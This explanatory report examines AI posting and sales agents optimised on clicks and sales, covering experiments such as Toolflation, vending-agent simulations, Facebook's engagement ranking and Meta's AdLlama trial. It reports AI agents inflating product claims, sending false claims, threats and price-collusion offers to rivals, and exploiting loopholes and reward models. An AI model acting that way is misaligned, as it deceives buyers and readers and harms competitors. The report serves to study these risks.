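# Autonomous marketing agents that post in public to raise sales

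## How a posting agent learns from sales, and who can be harmed

A posting agent is an AI system that decides on its own what to publish from a public account and when. Companies use such agents to market products on Instagram, X, TikTok and similar platforms, and judge them by a commercial metric such as clicks, orders, revenue or profit. The text usually comes from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. "Agent" has no settled definition, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, gives a workable one. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The simplest posting agent has one tool, which publishes posts. This section examines what harm such a narrow agent can do, to whom, and how anyone would notice.

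In *What is a social media AI agent?*, written for the social media software company Hootsuite, Rodrigue (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary scheduling software, which also publishes automatically. A scheduler publishes what a person gave it at the time the person set, whereas an agent chooses the content and the time and adjusts both based on the results.

### One turn of the loop

The agent first reads the results of its earlier posts and the seller's product record, which contains what the seller knows about the product, such as its materials, test results, price and stock. It then writes one or more drafts and publishes one. Over the next hours and days, the platform and the shop report how the post performed. They measure engagement (likes, replies, shares, clicks and time spent) and the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the platform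 showed the post. The seller usually cares most about conversions, the number of viewers who did what the seller wanted, which is mostly to buy. The agent uses these figures to change its approach and writes again.

Companies now sell parts of this loop. Meta suggests that users ask its assistant for a report every Monday on which Instagram content worked best over the past month and what to do differently (Axios, *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI*, 2026). The New York startup Leo AI cuts long recordings into short clips and tracks which of them bring traffic, leads and sales opportunities (Daftari, *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing*, 2026).

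The sales numbers are less precise than they look. Khaled Yafi, who runs the drinks manufacturer The Berry Company, told Daftari that tying increased sales directly to AI was proving difficult. Someone may see a post on Monday and buy the drink in a supermarket on Friday. An operator who wants a usable signal will therefore prefer numbers that arrive quickly and that software can trace to one post, such as clicks, or orders within a few days.

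### Three routes from the metric to the next post

The cheapest way to make an agent respond to sales is to show it the sales results of past posts, which requires no retraining. The operator can put those posts and results into the model's context, the text it reads before writing, or let the agent keep notes in a memory file.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied a close parallel. They took twenty real data-collection tools from an online store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and gave each tool a seller agent that could only rewrite the tool's description, in at most 300 characters. Before each rewrite, the seller received a sheet about its own tool, including one real output record. It also received every rival's current description and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. A one-sentence instruction set the goal of being chosen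 more often, without mentioning honesty or exaggeration. The buyers were also AI agents, and they chose using only the descriptions.

All five commercial models that served as sellers inflated their claims. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions each promised an average of 0.4 kinds of data that the tool failed to return for most products. In the last five of nineteen rewriting rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models and 5.6 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The sellers had both the instruction and the counts from the start, so the main experiment does not cleanly separate their effects. But the Gemini sellers also copied the rivals chosen most often, which they could have identified only from the counts. The Gemini inflation became mild when Tang and colleagues added a sentence to the goal asking sellers to claim only what their tool returned. It got worse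 when the researchers instead told sellers that revenue depended entirely on being chosen.

A profit target in the instructions had a similar effect in a longer simulation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The operators scored each agent on cumulative profit and gave no instructions about conduct. About one in eight emails (12.6%) contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an offer to collude, with false claims the most common. Low stock multiplied the odds of such an email by 1.58. These were private messages to rivals, so the 12.6% rate does not carry over to public marketing posts.

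Memory can lead an agent to repeat bad behavior. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a test in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. The test included a planted loophole that led to the solution, and three of the five models exploited it. They often needed several games to find it, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. A posting agent is in a similar position if its notes record that writing "only three left" doubled last week's orders, though a word game is quite different from selling products.

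Selection can improve an agent's posts without the model learning anything. The agent writes many versions of a post, tries each on a small audience and keeps the one that sells best. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates the classical result that, when scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N independent drafts beats the average draft by M_N standard deviations in expectation. M_N is at most √(2 log N) and approaches that value as N grows. The expected gain is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 drafts and about 2.5 with 100. A language model can easily write a hundred drafts of one post, which a human copywriter rarely does.

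The best-selling draft may win partly because it exaggerates. Suppose sales differ between drafts for three independent reasons: how well the draft explains the product, how far it exaggerates, and luck. If each follows a normal distribution, each contributes to the winner's expected lead in proportion to its share of the variance in sales. So if exaggeration accounts for half of the variance, it accounts for half of the expected lead. Choosing from more drafts can also make the winner worse for readers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways in which true quality can respond as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger. In one, quality improves steadily; in another, it rises and then falls past a threshold. Picking the best seller from five drafts may well give readers a better post, but picking it from five thousand may give them the post that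 misleads them most effectively.

Selection finds such lies easily because language models have already learned similar ones. *EvoEmo* (2025), a paper on agents that bargain over prices, points out that models are trained on sales manuals and advertising full of lines like "limited time offer", so optimisation doesn't have to invent manipulation, only find the prompts that bring it out.

The remaining route is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further and so changing its weights (the numbers that determine its output). An operator can train the model directly on the posts that sold, as *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did with simulated customers, or first train a reward model to predict sales from text and then train the posting agent to score well on it. Fine-tuning is the hardest of these routes to undo. An operator can delete a memory file or stop testing variants,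 but a learned behavior stays in the weights until further training removes it, and it may show up when the same model writes about a different product.

### Why the overstated post wins

In an invented example, a shop sells a travel mug whose product record shows that it kept coffee hot for four hours in a test. The agent drafts two posts, claiming "hot for four hours" in one and "hot all day" in the other. The second claim is misrepresentation, which means a product claim that contradicts or goes beyond what the seller knows about the product. The platform shows each post 10,000 times, and the commercial metric is orders within seven days.

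| Invented figures | "Hot for four hours" | "Hot all day" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders in the first week | 100 | 140 |
| Refunds in the four weeks after | 5 | 56 |
| Orders that stand | 95 | 84 |

On day seven the overstated post leads the honest one by 40 orders, so the agent models the next batch on it. Once the refunds come in, the shop has made less from the overstated post than from the honest one, but the accounts department records the refunds and the agent's results don't include them. Nobody asked the agent to exaggerate. The difference between the two drafts could have arisen by chance, and the agent would still have chosen the false one because it had more orders on day seven.

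Counting for five weeks instead of one fixes the problem with these figures, but it fails if most buyers don't bother to return the mug. If only 30 of the 140 return it, 110 orders stand and the overstated post still comes out ahead on the longer count. Just as many people have coffee that goes cold by the afternoon, but the count reflects that harm only when a buyer gets a refund.

The general point fits in one line. Let x be a post, M(x) the commercial metric expressed in money, H(x) the harm the post does to anyone, in the same units, and V(x) the value of the post once the harm counts. Then

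$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}[M(x)], \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad V(x)=\mathbb{E}[M(x)]-\mathbb{E}[H(x)].$$

The agent picks the post x* with the highest expected metric, regardless of H. This is dangerous when the same feature, such as a bolder promise, raises both sales and harm. If harm and sales are unrelated across the available posts, choosing this way does no particular damage.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how bad the outcome can get in theory when an optimiser is given a proxy, a stand-in goal that covers only some of the attributes people care about. If the proxy strictly increases with each attribute it covers and the optimisation settles at some point, every attribute left out ends at its minimum, because the attributes compete for the same resources. A posting agent has therefore not finished optimising while it can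 still raise sales by being less accurate.

Real posting agents are far from that limit. They publish perhaps a few dozen posts a week, and their underlying models are trained to some extent not to lie, which is presumably why four of the five seller models in *Toolflation* inflated only mildly. Adding more terms to the metric may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the same framework to an agent whose objective includes every attribute people care about, and still finds conditions under which optimisation ends in catastrophe.

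### Who bears the harm

The people on the losing end of H differ mainly in whether the seller ever hears from them.

- Buyers pay for something other than what the post described. Where inflation was worst in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the share of Amazon questions on which buyers got the data they wanted fell from 89% to about 30%, and picking a tool at random would have given 28%.
- Many more people read a post than buy. At a click-through rate of 2%, 98 of every 100 showings produce no click, yet a reader who never clicks may still come away believing that a supplement replaces a medicine. These readers ask for no refund and leave no trace in the shop's data.
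- Competitors lose sales to claims that they could match only by lying as well. The most capable Amazon tool went from about 63% of choices to 11% when Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote all the descriptions. When Claude Opus 5 wrote them its share rose to 70%, so better descriptions can also help the better product.
- A post may name a customer, a doctor or a rival's founder and attribute to them something they never said or did. They have no dealings with the seller and may not learn of the post for weeks.
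- Platforms depend on users believing that other people are there. X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). It has since added a test of whether a person runs a suspect profile, which Hutchinson covered in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026). The damage grows when one operator runs many accounts and hides the fact, which platforms call coordinated inauthentic behaviour.
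- The account's owner pays for refunds and legal trouble, and can lose the account. In October 2026 Meta's automated defences wrongly took the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement offline after someone's Claude tool had read profiles and posts in fast bursts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, quotes Meta's explanation that the pattern resembled bot traffic. The tool had only been reading.

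### What an agent can do with posts alone

Many of the usual worries about AI agents do not apply to one that can only publish posts. It cannot empty a bank account, delete a database or break into a server. When Anthropic had its model Claude rate almost a million tool calls for risk, the high end included moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory, retrieving patients' medical records and changing live web applications. A posting-only agent can do none of these. It also cannot email a customer privately, which Anthropic counts among the irreversible actions that made up 0.8% of the total. A public post is easier to withdraw than an email, but deleting it does not undo its effect on people who have already read it.

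The agent's remaining effects come from what other people and machines do after reading its posts. The sellers in *Toolflation* could use only 300 characters of text, yet that text redirected thousands of choices to tools that answered almost no questions. A post can send followers to a payment page, prompt them to attack a critic, or reach a competitor. In one of the emails that Li and colleagues collected, a vending agent proposed that rivals align on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. A public post announcing a "fair price for our street" could serve as much the same offer to a rival's agent that read it.

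The restriction must also hold in practice. PostEverywhere, a company that connects Claude or ChatGPT to eleven social platforms, advertises 33 tools for this on its page *Social Media Scheduling Made Simple*. Besides publishing posts, the tools read analytics and manage webhooks (automatic messages to other software). An owner who thinks the agent only posts may have given it more access than they realize.

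### How common posting agents are in late 2026

The largest published figure is for a related product, Meta's Business Agent, which answers customers, recommends products and closes sales in private chats on WhatsApp and Messenger rather than in public posts. Meta (2026) announced in June that more than a million businesses were using it. In August, a month after its mass removal of chatbot accounts, X began letting brands build automated response agents (Hutchinson, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*, 2026). In September, Meta launched agentic tools for small businesses that connect to partner apps (Hutchinson, *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs*, 2026).

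Marketing appears to make up a modest share of AI agent use. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its business customers in late 2025 and early 2026. The software company Cosmic, citing Anthropic's chart, puts marketing and copywriting at 4.4% and sales and customer management at 4.3%. Across all fields, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures cover only one provider and are nearly a year old.

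Vendors sell the complete loop. Bolta's *AI Social Media Manager*, from $19 a month, offers agents that draft, schedule and publish posts with the customer's approval, and use the results to inform the next post. None of these counts includes how often customers leave the approval step switched on. It is also not clear whether removing the person raises sales. Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing at King's College London, told Daftari that most of the experimental evidence for better sales concerns AI that assists people rather than agents working alone. In one experiment Acar cited, teams working with AI agents produced 50% more advertisements per worker, but the campaigns did not perform significantly better overall.

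## Feeds ranked for engagement: Facebook's 2018 change and the audits of Twitter and X

Platforms rewarded posts that drew attention long before companies could hand an account to a language model. When someone opens Facebook or X, a ranking algorithm scores the available posts and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the feed. The score is largely a prediction of how much that person will engage with the post. Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its ranking is unusually well documented because the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed the company's internal notes about it in 2021.

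### How Facebook scored a post

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and for years users had been posting less about their own lives. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favor exchanges between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had suggested was bad for mental health. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less public motive in internal memos, which showed that the company was worried about the decline in engagement and wanted users to comment more again.

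Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They based the points partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. They also based them on predictions of how many more posts people would write, which came from experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments.

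For a post x, the score works roughly like this:

$$\mathrm{MSI}(x)=\sum_{i} w_i\,c_i$$

The sum runs over all interactions i with the post. The weight w is the number of points for that kind of interaction, and c is a multiplier for how close the two people are. Members of the same group got a multiplier of 0.5 and strangers 0.3. The table gives the weights at launch and the later cuts that *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traced through the documents.

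| Interaction | Points in early 2018 | Later weight, where reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018, 1.5 in 2020, 0 from September 2020 |
| "Love" or "sad" reaction | 5 | 4 later in 2018, 1.5 in 2020, then 2 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (Metz), or 30 if "significant" (Hagey and Horwitz) | |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | |

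A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. The formula scored friendly and hostile comments the same way, so a five-word insult from a stranger earned nine points, even with the multiplier for strangers. A like earned at most one point, unless some closer tie carried a multiplier above one.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But many users surveyed by data scientists that summer felt that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

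### Publishers and parties adapt

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year.

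Facebook's own researchers soon found a similar pattern. In a November 2018 memo, one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed in a check of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is the closest the documents come to a posting agent's situation, because clicks matter commercially to a publisher that sells advertising. The finding is only a correlation, since a sensational headline could produce both the clicks and the angry comments. The researcher expected some publishers to do the right thing and others to maximize profit at their audience's expense.

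Political parties told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

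These are parties' accounts of their own conduct, and a party that has become more hostile has a reason to blame an algorithm. Spain also had the Catalan independence crisis at the time, which could have made its politics angrier under any ranking system. Still, the Polish team described a specific change in what it published and gave its reason. Together with the complaints from other countries, this is fairly strong evidence that professional posters adapted to the ranking, and weaker evidence that the ranking made politics as a whole more hostile.

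### What it took to cut the weights

The angry reaction probably made up a small part of the total score, though it is the best-known part of this story. According to a 2020 document, users clicked it 429 million times a week and clicked "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have added only about 3% as many points as the likes. Comments and reshares, with weights of up to 30, could raise a divisive post's score far more.

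However, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that the angry reaction was much more frequent on low-quality news, health misinformation and toxic political posts. Staff proposed cutting the reaction's weight in the ranking that year, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. After Facebook set the weight to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

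Facebook's ranking boosted posts that it predicted would keep drawing comments and shares down a long chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts curbed false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the metric that had caused the problem.

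Penalties could also fail because they removed only a share of a post's score. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even after the penalty. An owner who deducts a fixed share of a posting agent's score for each false claim would have the same problem whenever one false post brought in far more sales than all the honest ones.

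### Auditing Twitter's ranking from outside

Facebook's documents cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, designed to separate the two effects.

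The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author sounded and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown similar tweets.

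The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed differ from one another. Psychologists often call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Tweets chosen by the algorithm, compared with the chronological feed | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
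| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility toward the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows compare engagement with stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Yet readers rated the political tweets it selected as less welcome than the ones they would have seen in time order. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit found a conflict between engagement and stated preference for political tweets but not for tweets overall. The audit left out promoted tweets, so it gives no direct evidence about advertising.

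Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The result was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same, so ranking by stated preference would not have removed it, at least with so few tweets to choose from.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit captured a single moment in early 2023. However, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) supports its main result. It also compared people's ranked timelines with tweets from the accounts they followed, and found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

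In a newer study, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere collected the feeds of 715 American X users, surveyed the users' values, and found that the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *斯坦福大学研究* (2026). Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, attributes the mismatch to people arguing with posts they dislike. A reply counts as engagement whether it expresses interest or disgust, just as a five-word insult counted as a significant comment on Facebook. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, said that X had since cut its recommendations of rage bait by a factor of ten. If so, the study's results apply to an older version of the feed.

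### Do ranked feeds change what people think?

The largest experiments on whether feeds change political attitudes found almost no effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their hostility toward the other party did not measurably change.

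*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes two companion experiments that also found no detectable change in political polarization. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, offered possible reasons in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a statement from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The experiments may have been too short, the platforms had been around for years, and people also get information elsewhere.

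Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. In a separate dataset, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% over an overlapping period. The ordinary algorithm may therefore have filtered out more misinformation during the experiment than it usually did. This weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources more than the one about attitudes, which two other experiments support.

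Switching an algorithm off may also fail to show what it did when people first started using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching between X's chronological and algorithmic feeds in both directions, with 4,965 users over about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They moved a random half of the chronological-feed users to the algorithmic feed. Those users' engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their views.

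The likely explanation is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. New users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and people who left it kept the accounts they already followed. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. But if the explanation is right, the Meta experiments started too late to measure much of the effect, because their participants had already built their networks while using ranked feeds.

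Changing what a ranked feed shows can also slightly change how people feel about political opponents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the X feeds of 1,256 people during a ten-day study in the summer of 2024. Participants who saw fewer hostile or antidemocratic political posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Rates of liking and resharing did not change significantly.

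The longest of these tests followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried five alternative ranking systems, which variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones or added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A less divisive feed seems to reduce engagement only slightly, which is consistent with what happened when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions.

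Each of these experiments changed the ranking for only a few thousand readers, so publishers had no reason to write differently. The experiments therefore miss the effect that BuzzFeed and the Polish party described, and Stray and colleagues suspect that creators' incentives may matter even more than the direct effects they measured. Clementson's central argument in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) is that people who post learn from the ranking which posts spread, and this gradually changes the supply of posts available to everyone.

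### From choosing posts to writing them

A ranking algorithm can only choose among posts that someone has already written. A posting agent writes its own posts, so it can adapt them to the ranking by itself. The Polish party needed a team of people to notice what worked and decide to turn negative, and the Spanish parties claimed some reluctance. An agent's reluctance depends on its training and instructions. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, adding a single sentence about honesty made a large difference to the worst sellers.

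The platform's ranking also affects an agent that its owner judges only by sales. The number of orders from a post is

$$\text{orders}=\text{showings}\times\text{click-through rate}\times\text{share of clickers who buy},$$

and the ranking largely determines the first factor. Suppose, in an invented example, that a plain description of the mug gets 10,000 showings. If 2% of them lead to a click and 5% of the clickers buy, the shop gets 10 orders. Another post calls people who use paper cups lazy and selfish. It starts an argument, and the platform shows it 40,000 times. Only 1% of showings lead to a click and only 4% of clickers buy, but that still makes 16 orders. The insulting post is less persuasive at every step and wins on reach. It also contains no false statement about the mug, so checking its claims against the product record would not catch it.

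It is uncertain how often real products would sell this way. Most of the evidence on ranking concerns politics, where people are easily angered, and a brand that insults people may lose customers in ways that one week's orders don't show. Even in politics, Piccardi and colleagues found that the hostile posts they studied got no more engagement than moderate political posts. Ranking can also favor harmless posts. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, posts from entertainment accounts were 21.5% more likely to appear under X's algorithm than in chronological order, so an agent selling mugs might well do best with jokes.

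An agent would not need to know in advance how a feed ranks posts. Facebook kept its ranking weights secret, but publishers still worked out from their own data which posts succeeded. An agent that tests many drafts can do the same faster and adjust when the platform changes its formula. A company can also train the agent's writing model directly on response data, as Meta has done with a model that writes advertisements.

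## Field trials of models trained on clicks and purchases

Meta trained AdLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, on clicks to rewrite ads for businesses that advertise on Facebook. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Meta at the time, describe how they trained the model and then tested it on nearly 35,000 advertisers in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

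An advertiser types an ad into Meta's Text Generation tool, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser can edit or ignore them and picks up to five texts to run. Meta's delivery system then favors the ones that perform best. When Meta released the tool in November 2023, its model was trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. With AdLlama, Meta tried to use data about what people click instead.

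### How AdLlama learned from clicks

Pictures and target audiences also affect clicks, so the researchers needed ads that differed only in their wording. They took these from an older Meta tool that let advertisers test several human-written texts for the same ad. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and built about 7 million pairs from them. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the better one.

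They used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any ad text a score r. The scores relate to the pairs through a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are the two texts. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as likely as possible. The researchers also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

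The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was probably low partly because the data was noisy. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 showings produce about 60 clicks, give or take 8 by chance, so luck must have decided many of the pairs. A weak signal can still be useful when a model learns from millions of examples.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes ads, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Developers commonly train chatbots this way on the judgments of paid raters. Jiang and colleagues replaced the raters with Facebook users, who rate an ad by clicking on it or not, and called the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. The training maximizes

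$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\,\big],$$

where x is the original ad, y is the rewritten one and π is the model in training. The KL term measures how far the model's writing has drifted from that of a reference model, and β sets how much drift costs. The last term, weighted by α, penalizes long texts, because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

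No term in this objective measures whether the ad is true. If "hot all day" had drawn more clicks for the travel mug than "hot for four hours", the training data would record it as the better text. The drift penalty offers limited protection because "all day" is an ordinary advertising phrase that the reference model might well have written.

The researchers ran into one kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward model. After enough training, the scores kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. To decide which saved version of the model to keep, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small number of human judgments. These checks can catch nonsense but are less suited to catching exaggeration. If bold promises draw clicks in one part of the data, they probably do in the other too, and both reward models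 will favor them.

### What the Facebook trial measured

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 17,217 US advertisers AdLlama and another 17,632 an imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in those ten weeks. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher in relative terms for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, which is good evidence of an improvement but leaves its size uncertain.

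Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, while the number of ads stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The additional variations also gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from selection rather than better writing.

The paper and its appendix report clicks, showings, and the numbers of ads and variations. They include no measure of whether the ads were truthful and no data on complaints, refunds or purchases. The most relevant passage is a remark that, in the imitation model's training data, rewrites by a larger language model had "higher hallucination rates" than rewrites by people, but the paper gives no figures. Its limitations section discusses creativity, tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but not accuracy.

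The researchers call the click-through rate a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal about each text. But a false promise can win clicks more easily than purchases. If a reader clicks on an ad that says "hot all day", finds "four hours" on the product page and leaves, the click still counts as a success. El and Zou found that misrepresentation rose when they trained models on the choices of simulated buyers. The Facebook trial can't show whether the same effect occurs among real users.

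Two features of the trial limited the possible damage. AdLlama learned from one fixed set of past ads, all written by people, and not from the results of its own ads. An advertiser also had to select each text before the public saw it. Advertisers know their products and can reject false claims, although they also profit from the clicks.

Jiang and colleagues propose refining the model further by repeatedly feeding the results of its ads back into training, which would let it discover kinds of text that no advertiser had tried. A posting agent regularly fine-tuned on its own sales works this way. They also suggest weighting the click-through rate by how likely advertisers are to select a text. That would help if advertisers reliably rejected false claims, but if they mostly approve whatever sounds plausible, the model would learn to write plausible false claims.

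### A sales agent on 100 websites

A newer trial, reported in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), did measure purchases, returns, complaints and unsupported claims. It tested Javo, an AI sales agent that chats with visitors on a company's website. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, which operates Javo. Tannenbaum states that the trial had no registration, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

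AISO Boost built Javo from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and 4.6 million commercial conversations. The model first learned to imitate the sellers, then trained on 190,000 pairs of seller replies from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Another 34,000 examples taught it constraints, such as not offering discounts that the site's policy doesn't mention and not making claims that aren't in the catalog.

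The trial ran from May to September 2026 on 60 online shops, 25 travel sites and 15 service businesses. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to GPT-5.2 (OpenAI's general-purpose model), to no agent or, on 20 sites, to human chat staff. On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, visitors assigned to Javo brought in 10.0% more revenue, after refunds and cancellations, than visitors with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). This average includes everyone assigned to Javo, though only about 8% wrote to it.

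Among visitors who started a chat, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. With Javo, 11.26% of chatting visitors converted, about the same as with human staff (11.20%). Javo cost 6 cents per conversation, compared with $3.40 for a person. At that price, a company has a strong reason to use an agent even if the agent sells no better than its employees.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Javo's revenue per visitor was 10.0% above no agent and 16.9% above GPT-5.2, which implies that adding GPT-5.2 reduced revenue by about 6%, a surprisingly large loss from an optional chat window. Visitors who never wrote a message saw the same window and greeting with either model, so the whole 16.9% difference must come from the 8% who chatted. If their orders were of similar size under both models, those 8% would have to account for more than three-quarters of all revenue. Larger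 orders with Javo could explain part of the difference.

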